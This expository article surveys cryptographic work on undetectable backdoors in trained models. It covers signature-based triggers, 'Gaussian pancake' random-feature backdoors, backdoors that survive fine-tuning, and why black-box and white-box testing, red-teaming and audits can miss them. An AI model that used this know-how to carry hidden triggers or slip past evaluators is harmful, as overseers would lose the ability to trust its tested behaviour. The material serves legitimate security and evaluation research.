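# Computational and Statistical Indistinguishability of Trained Models with Hidden Behaviours

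## What it means for two trained models to be indistinguishable

A machine-learning model has a hidden behaviour if it does something on some inputs that ordinary testing does not reveal. Training sometimes produces hidden behaviours that nobody intended. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone adds deliberately and retains the means to activate. Since 2022 a small group of cryptographers has studied how well a backdoor can be hidden, using the standards cryptography applies to secrets. They ask whether any test could distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, and whether any such test could finish in a feasible time. The two answers can differ, and many results in this subject depend on the difference.

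*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier. This model takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan and outputs "approve" or "deny". The bank tests it on past applications that the company never saw, finds the promised accuracy, and puts it into service. But the company has built the model so that a slight change to any application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, turns the output into "approve", and it now tells paying customers how to make the change. The bank's test was very unlikely to catch this, because applications with the right last digits almost never turn up in a random sample.

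The bank wants to know whether it received the model it ordered. The company is the *planter*, and *honest training* is the training procedure it claims to have run. A *trigger* is an input, or a change to an input, that activates the backdoor, and the *key* is the secret information that lets its holder produce triggers. A *tester* (called a "distinguisher" in the papers) is any procedure that tries to tell a backdoored model from an honest one.

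### Two training procedures, one delivered model

The bank ordered the result of a random training procedure, not a particular model. The computer draws the starting weights (the numbers that training then adjusts) at random, and it usually picks the training examples for each step at random too. Two runs on the same data therefore give different weights, and either result is what the bank asked for. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) note in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that a training procedure is thus a probability distribution over models. Honest training and the planter's procedure are two such distributions, and the bank holds a single draw from one of them without knowing which. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if the two distributions are indistinguishable.

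Indistinguishability cannot be usefully defined for two fixed models, because some fast program always tells them apart. If one model is honest and the other is backdoored, a short program can store a copy of the backdoored file and output "backdoored" when its input matches the copy. Nobody could write that program without already knowing which model is backdoored, but a definition that covers all fast programs has to include it. Kalavasis and colleagues meet the same obstacle when they consider hiding a backdoor behind one fixed hard puzzle, because a tester with the solution hard-coded can detect the backdoor immediately. Whoever plants the backdoor therefore has to draw a fresh secret each time.

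Undetectability concerns the distribution over delivered models, not the distribution over one model's outputs, such as the different answers a chatbot gives to the same question on different days. Outputs matter only as evidence that a tester may collect. Measuring accuracy is one such test, so if honest training yields accurate models, an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost intact, which means that triggers must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

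Indistinguishability is defined relative to honest training, so the definition must specify which models count as honestly trained. This can be difficult. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in image classifiers that are already trained, whose weights are fixed numbers with no obvious distribution behind them. They create a distribution by adding a little random noise to the weights, and they treat the noisy classifiers as the honest ones. They show that the noise changes none of a classifier's predictions, under a condition on its confidence. Their theorem is about the difference between backdoored classifiers and these noisy honest ones, so it does not apply if a bank expects weights without added noise.

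### Advantage and distance

A tester's *advantage* is the probability that it outputs "backdoored" on a backdoored model minus the probability that it does so on an honest one. A tester that flags 70% of both kinds of model has an advantage of 0, and its verdicts are worthless. A tester that flags 70% of backdoored models and 60% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1. If a bank thinks a model is equally likely to be backdoored or honest, an advantage of $a$ raises the chance of a correct verdict from 1/2 to $1/2 + a/2$, so an advantage of 0.1 raises it from 50% to 55%.

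The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest advantage that any tester can have, with no limit on its computing time. For distributions with densities $p$ and $q$ it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx,$$

and the tester that reaches it is easy to describe, if not to run. It flags exactly those models that are more probable under the planter's procedure than under honest training.

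Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares the planter's random choices to a loaded die. Suppose the loaded die shows a six with probability 1/4 and each other face with probability 3/20. Given one roll of either this die or a fair one, the best tester flags only a six, and its advantage is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. Given a thousand rolls, the tester could count sixes and be nearly certain which die it had. The bank gets only one draw, but that draw is a whole network, which may contain many thousands of random weights. A slight bias in how the planter draws each weight can therefore add up to a large distance between the two distributions over models.

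Two distributions are *statistically indistinguishable* if their total variation distance is small. This guarantee is strong because it covers every property anyone might measure. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) achieve it for one class of networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In their example, an honest classifier has 99% accuracy, so if the distance is $\epsilon$, the backdoored version has an accuracy of at least 99% − $\epsilon$.

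### Tests that finish in time

Banks have limited computing time. To include this limit in the definition, cryptographers give each scheme a *security parameter*, a whole number $n$ that sets the size of the problem and is typically the length of the secret key in bits. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. Trying every $n$-bit key can take $2^n$ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial.

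A quantity is *negligible* if, for every polynomial, it falls below one over that polynomial once $n$ is large enough. Kalavasis and colleagues give the examples $1/2^n$ and $1/n^{\log\log n}$, which are negligible, and $1/n^{10}$, which is not. The definition uses this threshold because a polynomial-time tester can repeat an attempt polynomially many times, and a negligible chance of success remains negligible after those repeats.

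Two distributions over models are *computationally indistinguishable* if every polynomial-time tester has negligible advantage. In symbols, with an output of 1 standing for "backdoored", every polynomial-time tester $T$ must satisfy

$$\left|\Pr_{M \leftarrow \text{honest}}[T(M)=1]-\Pr_{M \leftarrow \text{planter}}[T(M)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

This statement concerns what happens as $n$ grows, not any particular $n$. At $n = 128$, the non-negligible $1/n^{10}$ is about one in $10^{21}$, while the negligible $1/n^{\log\log n}$ is about one in 800,000 (with logarithms to base 2). The order reverses only when $n$ passes $2^{1024}$. So a proof of negligible advantage shows that a planter can make detection infeasible by raising $n$, but the bank needs a separate calculation to find how hard detection is for the model it actually received. Some proofs also give a weaker guarantee than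 negligible advantage. The hardness assumption that Choudhary and colleagues start from guarantees only that a tester's advantage tends to zero, at no specified rate.

The definition comes from cryptography. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing by requiring that no efficient procedure could tell the encryptions of two messages apart. Andrew Yao stated the idea for probability distributions in general the same year. Goldwasser is also the first author of the 2022 paper with the bank, which applies the definition, nearly unchanged, to trained models.

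### Far apart, yet indistinguishable

The standard example of two distributions that are far apart but computationally indistinguishable comes from a *pseudorandom generator*, a fixed, public procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. A generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 has only $2^{128}$ seeds, so it can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ strings of 256 bits. A tester that flags a string exactly when some seed produces it will flag every output of the generator, but it will flag a truly random string with probability at most $2^{128}/2^{256} = 2^{-128}$. Its advantage is therefore at least $1 - 2^{-128}$, and so is the total variation distance, which can be at most 1.

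This tester is hard to run. It has to find out whether a suitable seed exists, and the obvious way is to try all $2^{128}$ of them, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A machine that tried $10^{18}$ seeds a second would need about ten trillion years. Nobody knows a substantially better method for a well-designed generator, and cryptographers believe none exists.

That is believed but not proved. According to the primer *Pseudorandom Generators*, generators that fool every polynomial-time tester exist if and only if *one-way functions* do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert: given its value on a random input, a polynomial-time procedure has only a negligible chance of finding any input with that value. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate, since recovering the primes means factoring the product. Nobody has proved that a one-way function exists, and a proof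 would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is itself a major open problem.

The converse matters more for trained models. Goldreich (2003), summarising his 1990 note, reports that one can build a pseudorandom generator from any two efficiently samplable distributions that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. The gap between the statistical and computational standards therefore exists if and only if one-way functions do. If no one-way functions exist, and a planter efficiently produces models that are statistically far from honest ones, some efficient tester can tell the two apart with non-negligible advantage.

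How does anyone get from a belief about random strings to a theorem about models? By a *proof by reduction*. One supposes that a good tester for models exists and uses it as a component in a procedure that breaks something cryptographers believe to be unbreakable. A toy version of an idea in Kalavasis and colleagues shows how this works:

- Honest training ends by writing into each loan model a random 256-bit string $r$ and a rule: run the generator on 128 designated bits of the application, and if the result is $r$, output "approve". Since $r$ is random, the chance that any seed at all produces it is at most $2^{-128}$, so the rule almost certainly never fires.
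- The planter does the same, except that it picks a secret 128-bit password and sets $r$ to the generator's output on that password. Its models have a backdoor, and the password is the key.
- Suppose a polynomial-time tester separates the two kinds of model with advantage $a$. Then anyone who holds a 256-bit string and wants to know whether it is random or pseudorandom can train a loan model, write the string into the place of $r$, and run the tester on the result. A random string gives an honest model, and a pseudorandom string gives a backdoored one. The tester's verdict on the model is then a verdict on the string, with the same advantage $a$.

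If no polynomial-time procedure can tell pseudorandom strings from random ones with more than negligible advantage, then $a$ is negligible. This holds even though the tester may read the entire model and the two distributions over models are almost as far apart as possible.

The proof is sound, but its example is unrealistic. No real training procedure writes such a rule into its models, and a bank that found one would question why it was there. Much of the effort in serious constructions goes into making the honest model resemble one that people actually train. Choudhary and colleagues use the same form of reduction but start from a statistical problem called sparse PCA (principal component analysis). The task is to decide whether a set of random vectors is pure noise or has some extra variance along one unknown direction with few non-zero entries. They use these vectors in place of the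 noise on the weights, so a tester that spotted the backdoor would also solve the statistical problem.

### Queries, computing time and access

Testers are limited by their access to the model as well as by computing time. A tester with *black-box access* can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A tester with *white-box access* receives the model's full description, including its weights. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) set out a version in *Backdoors in ML Models* in which the white-box tester also receives the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a tester weaker than either, which sees only averages such as the error rate on ordinary data, roughly what the bank had after its spot check.

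For a tester with black-box access, the number of queries is a separate limit from computation time. A polynomial-time tester can make only polynomially many queries, but a tester that makes few queries could still compute for a very long time between them. Would that extra computation help it tell the two models apart?

With a fixed number of black-box queries, unlimited computing time does not help a tester detect a simple enough backdoor. Suppose the planter draws a 128-bit string $v$ uniformly at random and alters an honest model so that it outputs "approve" whenever 128 designated bits of the input equal $v$, and is otherwise unchanged. The tester makes $q$ queries, each of which tries one candidate for $v$. Until a query hits $v$, every answer is the same as the honest model's, so the tester learns only that the strings it has tried are wrong, and no amount of computing can extract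 more from the answers. The tester's chance of hitting $v$ within $q$ queries is at most $q/2^{128}$, and so is its advantage in telling the two models apart. For a trillion queries, this bound is about $3 \times 10^{-27}$.

This argument relies only on the fact that a random $n$-bit condition holds on any given input with probability $2^{-n}$, which Goldwasser and colleagues prove for a warm-up construction of the same type. The argument does not use one-way functions.

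The scheme fails under white-box access because the string $v$ is in the model's code. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that anyone who reads the code of such a password check learns both that there is a backdoor and how to use it. With white-box access and unlimited time, the best possible advantage is by definition the total variation distance, so a planter who expects the bank to read the weights must either rely on the limit on the reader's computing time or reduce that distance.

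### Three things the bank might want to know

So far the tester has only had to decide whether the model is backdoored. The bank might also want to know what the trigger is, or whether a particular application is a trigger. Answering one of these questions need not answer the others, as small changes to the password example show.

If $v$ is stored in the code, reading the code settles all three. Suppose instead that the planter stores the pseudorandom generator's output on $v$, and that honest models contain no such rule. A reader of the code sees the rule and knows that the model is backdoored, but finding the trigger now requires inverting the generator, which is infeasible. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues build from digital signatures are much the same. Quanta Magazine explains that looking inside the model may reveal that a backdoor exists, but not how to use it.

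If honest models also contain the rule, with a random string in it as in the reduction above, then deciding whether the model is backdoored becomes infeasible too. The bank can still check the application on the screen as easily as before, by running the rule on it and seeing whether it fires.

Even a tester with unlimited time has almost no advantage over guessing when deciding whether a model was backdoored using the statistically undetectable method of Bogdanov and colleagues. The tester could find a working key by exhaustive search, but this would not help it decide, because honestly trained networks of that class also contain such keys, although nobody holds them.

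Because undetectable backdoors exist, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different problem, in which a defender receives the full model and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. Their results differ between defenders with unlimited time and defenders limited to polynomial time. A reliable check of this kind would be enough for the bank to keep out bought approvals, even if it never learned that the model had a backdoor. The bank would have to run the check on every application, and the company must have no chance to alter the model after delivery.

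## Proofs about testers who can only query the model

A backdoor triggered by a random 128-bit password defeats a tester who can only query the model, but anyone who reads the code or sees a single trigger learns the password. The warm-up construction of Goldwasser and colleagues shares both weaknesses. It splits the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and fires when the parity of the number of non-negative entries in each group matches the corresponding bit of a secret $n$-bit string. The planter can turn any input into a trigger by flipping at most one sign per group. But a loan customer who has bought one doctored application can recover the secret string by counting the same way, and then sell approvals in competition with the company.

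Their main construction for black-box testers replaces the password with a digital signature. Nobody can then make a new trigger from the code or old triggers, although someone who reads the code can still see that it contains something odd.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme lets one person vouch for a message so that everyone can check it and nobody else can imitate it. It consists of three procedures:

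- Key generation produces a matched pair, a secret *signing key* and a public *verification key*.
- Signing takes the signing key and a message, and outputs a signature, here a string of $n$ bits.
- Verification takes the verification key, a message and a purported signature, and accepts or rejects.

Phone makers protect software updates this way. The phone stores the verification key so it can check that an update is genuine, but a thief who takes the phone apart cannot sign a fake one.

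Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game. An attacker has the verification key and can ask the signer to sign any messages he likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. He wins if he then produces a message and a valid signature that the signer never gave him for that message. A scheme is *strongly unforgeable* if every polynomial-time attacker wins with only negligible probability. It is called "strongly" unforgeable because even a new signature on a message the signer has already signed counts as a forgery. By 1990, Moni Naor, Moti Yung and John Rompel had shown that one-way functions are enough to build such schemes.

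### The construction

Let $h$ be an honestly trained model that takes $d$ bits and outputs a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means "approve". The planter reads each input as three parts $(w, y, \sigma)$. The last part, $\sigma$, has the length of a signature, $y$ is a single bit, and $w$ is everything else. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

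The model contains the verification key, and the planter keeps the signing key. To get an application approved, the planter sets the bit $y = 0$, signs $(w, y)$, and overwrites the last $n+1$ positions with $y$ and the signature, leaving the rest unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable relative to it. The planter needs no training data and no influence over training, because the construction starts from a finished model. The construction also works for neural networks, since a network of threshold units (units that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some value, and 0 otherwise) can carry out any verification procedure. The planter can keep the added part shallow by including every intermediate step of the verification in the signature, which makes the signature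 longer but lets the network check all the steps at once.

The signature has to fit into the input. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures. A decimal digit holds about 3.3 bits, so one signature would fill about 155 digits, far more than could be hidden at the end of a requested loan amount. Images have more room. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, and nobody would see a change in the lowest bit of 513 of them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes an image classifier with a signature-verification circuit attached in this way.

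### From a differing input to a forged signature

The two models $h$ and $\tilde h$ can differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Suppose someone has an efficient method that receives the complete code of $\tilde h$ and finds an input where it differs from $h$. A forger could use the method as follows:

1. The forger receives a verification key from a signer and does not know the matching signing key.
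2. He trains an honest model $h$ himself and attaches the verification circuit with the key he received. This gives exactly the kind of model the planter delivers, because the planter's model does not contain the signing key either.
3. He runs the method on this model. If it finds an input $(w, y, \sigma)$ where the two models differ, then $\sigma$ must be a valid signature of $(w, y)$.
4. He outputs that message and signature. Since he never asked the signer for anything, this is a forgery.

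The forger succeeds exactly as often as the method does, so the method's chance of success is negligible.

A tester with black-box access only has to output "backdoored" or "honest", not an input on which the two models differ. As with the password, the two models give the same answers until the tester queries a trigger, so its advantage is at most the probability that one of its queries carries a valid signature. The forger can run this tester too, check each query with the verification key, and output the first one that passes.

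If each query has a chance of at most $2^{-128}$ of carrying a valid signature, whatever the tester has seen before, then the chance that at least one of $2^{60}$ queries carries one is at most $2^{60} \times 2^{-128} = 2^{-68}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{-21}$. Sending that many queries at a million a second would take about 36,500 years. The theorem guarantees only that the chance is negligible. The figure of $2^{-128}$ is a common design target for real schemes, and confidence in it depends on the best attacks found so far.

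Bogdanov and colleagues describe the existence of one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption for this result. Against testers who can only query the model, the planter needs no assumption, since the random password works without one. The assumption is needed to protect against people who hold the code. If one-way functions did not exist, and the training data could be sampled efficiently, a reader of the code could work backwards from the delivered model to some random choices that would have led the planter's procedure to produce it. Rerunning the procedure with those choices would give the reader a working key with non-negligible probability.

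### What the bank can measure

The bank's accuracy check is one black-box test, so the backdoor changes the model's accuracy by at most a negligible amount. The same holds for its error rates on particular groups of customers, and for any other average the bank can estimate from queries.

Backdoors can also defeat tests of robustness. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to get a wrong output. Suppose the bank orders a classifier from a training method whose models have no adversarial examples. The planter can deliver a version in which every input has an adversarial example close by, and no efficient series of queries will reveal the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm can correctly certify which models are robust, because such an algorithm would also detect backdoors. The signature construction proves this for certifiers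 that only query the model. For certifiers that read the weights, the argument needs a backdoor that is hidden from them too.

### Old triggers do not help to make new ones

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *non-replicable* if seeing triggers does not help anyone without the key to make more. Their definition compares two kinds of attacker. The first can choose any inputs and have the planter turn them into triggers, while the second has only the model. For every efficient attacker of the first kind, there must be an efficient attacker of the second kind who finds new adversarial examples almost as often. The definition has to be comparative because even models without backdoors have adversarial examples.

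To see why the signature backdoor qualifies, suppose a customer buys a thousand triggers and tries to make one more. His new input cannot contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The strict rule is needed here because a weaker definition of security might let him alter a signature he had bought into a different valid signature on the same application. So anything he finds must be an adversarial example that does not rely on a signature. He could have found that without buying anything, by generating his own pair of keys, putting his own verification key into the model, signing a thousand triggers himself, and then using the same method.

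The signature covers $w$, so a customer also cannot move it to another application. In the simplified version that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues teach, the model reads both the message and the signature from the last few coordinates. Unless the message is tied to the rest of the input, a customer could copy those coordinates onto any other application. Their definition of non-replicability permits this because it considers only attackers who have the model and no triggers.

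Non-replicability also works against defenders. A bank that catches a thousand doctored applications is no closer to producing the next one for a demonstration.

The comparative definition doesn't settle how much the key helps. If anyone can find equally good adversarial examples without it, nobody needs to pay the company. Bogdanov and colleagues criticise the 2022 paper for not analysing this. Goldwasser and colleagues do argue that a backdoor needs much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. By a general geometric argument, most inputs of length $d$ lie within about $\sqrt{d}$ changes of a misclassified point, while a backdoor can need only $d^{\varepsilon}$ changes for any small $\varepsilon > 0$. This advantage may vanish at practical sizes. For the 150,528 values of the picture above, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, fewer than the 513 changes that an Ed25519 signature may require.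 Constant factors aside, the signature needs fewer changes only when $d$ exceeds about 263,000. Below that size the key is still useful, because it works on every input, gives the output the planter chose, and requires no search.

### Noticing a backdoor without being able to trigger it

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that someone with the weights can inspect the verification circuit. That person can tell from the circuit that the model has a backdoor, and from the rule that follows the circuit what the backdoor does. The same person can use the verification key to search the bank's records for applications that used the backdoor, and can also delete the circuit.

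Even so, the reader cannot produce one working trigger, because the forger's argument above applies even to a method that has the complete code. Red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave, therefore fails against this backdoor even if the searchers have every weight and can use any efficient search algorithm. If an auditor reports only misbehaviour that he can reproduce, he will have nothing to report. An auditor could still detect the backdoor if he recognised the signature check and asked why a loan classifier contains one.

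Someone reading the weights might not recognise the signature-verification circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it in their basic construction, but they also show that some lattice-based signature schemes have a verification procedure that fits into a network only four layers deep and looks more like an ordinary trained network. They could not prove that this version is undetectable to an efficient reader of the weights, and there is no proof that it is detectable.

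A bank can sometimes disable the backdoor without detecting it. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest overwriting the last coordinates of every input with random bits, which would destroy any signature stored there. This works only if the bank overwrites the right coordinates and the model doesn't need them. Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's output over many noisy copies of an input, is a related but more general method.

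### Training the model further

A bank might try to damage a backdoor by training the model further on the bank's own data. The usual method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of a loss (a measure of the model's error) with respect to that weight. If all the derivatives are zero, the weights don't change.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, whatever loss the bank uses. The new network computes the same function, is larger by a constant factor and has one extra layer. It consists of three copies of the original and a final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing a single weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's output, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to the final unit's own weights don't affect the result either, because the three copies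 always give the same output. A derivative measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, so every derivative is zero.

This rewriting is very artificial. The proof uses threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. As the weights change, the output of such a network stays constant almost everywhere and occasionally jumps, so gradient descent would hardly change the network even without the extra copies. For this reason, people don't train such networks by plain gradient descent. The rewriting also freezes the whole network along with the backdoor. A bank would see that its training had no effect, and anyone who looked inside the network would find three identical copies. The theorem doesn't cover changes to many weights at once, such as adding noise to all of them. It also covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs, which excludes weight decay, a common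 penalty on large weights.

More worryingly, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training without any rewriting. The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the verification circuit always rejects. If its last unit is a threshold unit or a ReLU (which outputs zero when its input is negative), the derivatives for all the circuit's weights are zero. The rest of the model can then learn normally from the new data while the backdoor stays in place.

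### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

The signature backdoor does nothing unless someone with the key prepares an input. In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers models whose triggers are rare in testing but common in use. One of the examples is a self-driving car that a company tests with very little snow and then sells in a snowy region. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average loss in use, on a scale from 0 to 1.

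Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a test input is a trigger, $\delta$ the probability that an input in use is one, and $L$ the extra loss on triggers. Srivastava shows that an evaluator who draws $m$ random test inputs must, for either the safe model or the unsafe one, make an average error of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, 100,000 tests, $\delta = 1/2$ and $L = 1$, that comes to about 0.11. More common triggers are easy to find. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, 2,996 random tests find at least one with 95% probability. For evaluators who choose their queries, Srivastava uses the password argument with more triggers, spread at random over a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, so $m$ queries find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$.

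The preprint's cryptographic theorem concerns a model for which every input in use is a trigger. The model relies on a *trapdoor one-way function* $f$, a one-way function that can be inverted with a secret called the trapdoor. An input is a pair of $n$-bit strings $(x, \pi)$, and it is a trigger if $f(\pi) = x$. A random test input is a trigger with probability $2^{-n}$. In use, someone with the trapdoor supplies the matching $\pi$ for every $x$. The theorem is that no efficient evaluator with black-box access can tell this model from a safe one.

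Srivastava assumes that the evaluator cannot compute $f$, and acknowledges that the result fails otherwise, since the evaluator could pick any $\pi$ and compute the matching $x$. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the 2022 theorem's, under which finding a trigger is infeasible even for someone who has all the code. The result also needs a stronger assumption, because every $x$ must have a matching $\pi$. This means $f$ must be a permutation, and nobody knows how to build a trapdoor permutation from an arbitrary one-way function.

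The proof also has a gap. It covers an evaluator who inverts $f$, computes $f$ or guesses at random, but an evaluator may also know some values of $f$ in advance. In RSA, the best-known trapdoor permutation, the function raises a number to a fixed power modulo a large product of primes. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the pair (1, 1) is a trigger under every key. A simpler construction gives the same conclusion with no cryptographic assumption. It uses a randomly chosen secret $n$-bit string $k$, and an input is a trigger when $x$ and $\pi$ differ in exactly the positions where $k$ has a 1. Each query tests one candidate for $k$, so $m$ queries find a trigger with probability at most $m/2^n$, while anyone who knows $k$ can turn any input into a trigger.

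There are other signs that the preprint needs revision. It describes the 2022 backdoors as built from pseudorandom functions, but the black-box construction uses signatures. A later proof still contains drafting remarks that correct the theorem it is proving. The preprint's cryptographic argument adds nothing to the 2022 result. Its bound for random testing is more useful because it doesn't require a planter or a secret, so it applies to hidden behaviours that arise by accident. But it is a worst-case bound, and Srivastava cautions that it does not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

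## Proofs about efficient testers who can read every weight

A reader of the weights can find the signature backdoor because its verification circuit has no counterpart in an honest model. To escape such a reader, the planter has to deliver a model in which every weight, and every relation between the weights, could have come from honest training. This is impossible for some training procedures. If honest training involves no random choices and the bank has the data, the bank can repeat the training and compare the result with the delivered model, and any difference exposes the planter. In the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, Kalavasis and colleagues call it unlikely that backdoors hidden from a reader of the weights exist for arbitrary training procedures.

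The planter therefore needs a procedure that leaves random numbers with a known distribution in the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues use random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. Their planter runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers.

### Random Fourier features

A network of this kind has one hidden layer of $m$ units. Each unit multiplies the $d$ input values by $d$ random weights, adds up the products, adds a random shift and takes a cosine. The output layer forms a weighted sum of the cosines, and the sign of that sum is the decision:

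$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product of the weight vector $g_i$ and the input $x$, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Honest training draws each entry of $g_i$ from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and each shift $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then freezes these values and fits only the output weights $w_i$ to the data.

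A random first layer is useful because it produces similar cosines for nearby inputs and unrelated ones for distant inputs. With enough units, the network does about as well as a classifier that compares each new input with nearby training examples. Freezing the first layer helps the planter because the bank expects to find standard normal numbers there, and no later step of training changes them.

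### A secret vector that reverses every cosine

The planter first draws a secret vector $s$, the key. To fill the first layer, it in effect draws standard normal vectors, as the honest procedure does, but keeps only those whose inner product with $s$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. It then trains the output layer as usual.

To activate the backdoor, the planter adds $s$ to the input. The quantity inside each cosine then rises by $\langle g_i,s\rangle$, which is roughly $k+\tfrac12$ for some whole number $k$. Since $\cos(2\pi t)$ repeats whenever $t$ grows by 1, the $k$ has no effect, and the extra half reverses the sign:

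$$\cos\big(2\pi(t+k+\tfrac12)\big)=\cos(2\pi t+\pi)=-\cos(2\pi t).$$

For example, a unit with $t = 0.1$ has a cosine of 0.81, and adding 3.5 to $t$ changes the cosine to −0.81. Because the sign flips in all $m$ units at once, the weighted sum changes sign too, whatever the output weights are. A rejected application is therefore approved, and vice versa. The trick still works if the bank insists on training the output layer with a method that certifies robustness.

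The reversal is approximate because the inner products are only close to half-integers. Suppose the network has 10,000 units, the squares of the output weights add up to 1, and each inner product is within $10^{-5}$ of a half-integer. The new sum is then within 0.0063 of the negative of the old one. An input whose old sum was smaller than 0.0063 in magnitude might not flip. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the planter can make the error smaller than the magnitude of the sum for every valid input.

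Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also describe a variant in which the inner products lie near whole numbers instead. Adding $s$ then leaves every cosine almost unchanged, so two very different inputs get the same output. They call such a pair a semantic collision. The company could use this variant to alter an approved application substantially without losing the approval, but not to turn a rejection into an approval.

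In both variants, a single trigger reveals the key. Anyone who has an application from before and after the company doctored it can subtract one from the other to get $s$. With $s$, they can reverse any decision in the half-integer version, or produce collisions in the whole-number version, as the company can. They can also prove to the bank that the model contains a backdoor by showing that the inner products of $s$ with the first layer's weight vectors all lie near half-integers, or all near whole numbers. The signature backdoor's key stays secret however many triggers the company sells, but someone who reads the weights can detect the backdoor. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could both keep its key secret and be undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

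### Why the weights look honest

Discarding vectors leaves the first layer's remaining weight vectors in thin parallel slices, stacked along the direction of $s$ with empty space between them. This distribution is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". The vectors still follow the normal distribution exactly in every direction at right angles to $s$. Someone who knew $s$ would see the slices at once, but a tester has to find the direction first.

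Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang studied this task in 2021 under the name *continuous learning with errors*. A tester receives many pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is a standard normal vector with $n$ entries and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. Either every $z$ is random, or the pairs share a secret vector $s$ and

$$z=\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $e$ is a small random error and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The tester has to decide which is the case. The vectors $y$ whose $z$ comes out near 1/2 are the planter's pancakes. Bruna and colleagues proved a hardness result for the slices near 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues sketch how to adapt the proof to 1/2.

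The evidence that this task is hard comes from a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of all points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors. In high dimensions, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector, even to within a polynomial factor. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for continuous learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for this problem on every lattice, including the hardest. So the planter need not worry that its random choices will usually produce an easy case. The assumption is also well tested, since much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the hardness of lattice problems.

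The rest of the proof has the same form as the one for the loan models with a random string in them. If a tester could separate backdoored networks from honest ones, anyone could use it to determine the origin of a set of vectors. They would make the vectors a network's first layer, draw the shifts, train the output layer and run the tester on the result.

This holds even if the tester has the training data and all the random numbers used in training. A bank could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran exactly the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but the company could supply a valid proof and still deliver a backdoored model. The bank would also have to certify the random numbers.

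Goldwasser and colleagues also limit how many input values a trigger changes. They spread a secret with $n$ entries, where $n$ is much smaller than $d$, over $n$ randomly chosen positions of the input. The weights at all other positions are normally distributed random numbers. The trigger then changes only $n$ of the $d$ values, and $n$ can be as small as $d^{\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

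### What an unlimited tester would find

A tester with unlimited time could lay a fine grid over all possible secrets and check whether any candidate on it has inner products near half-integers with all the weight vectors. For $n = 100$ and a picture with 150,528 colour values, with "near" meaning within a thousandth, a sufficiently fine grid has about $10^{880}$ candidates. In an honest network, a given candidate has about a 1/500 chance of passing the check for one weight vector, and about a $10^{-1080}$ chance of passing for 400. The chance that any candidate passes is therefore at most about $10^{-200}$. In a backdoored network, the candidates closest to $s$ pass.

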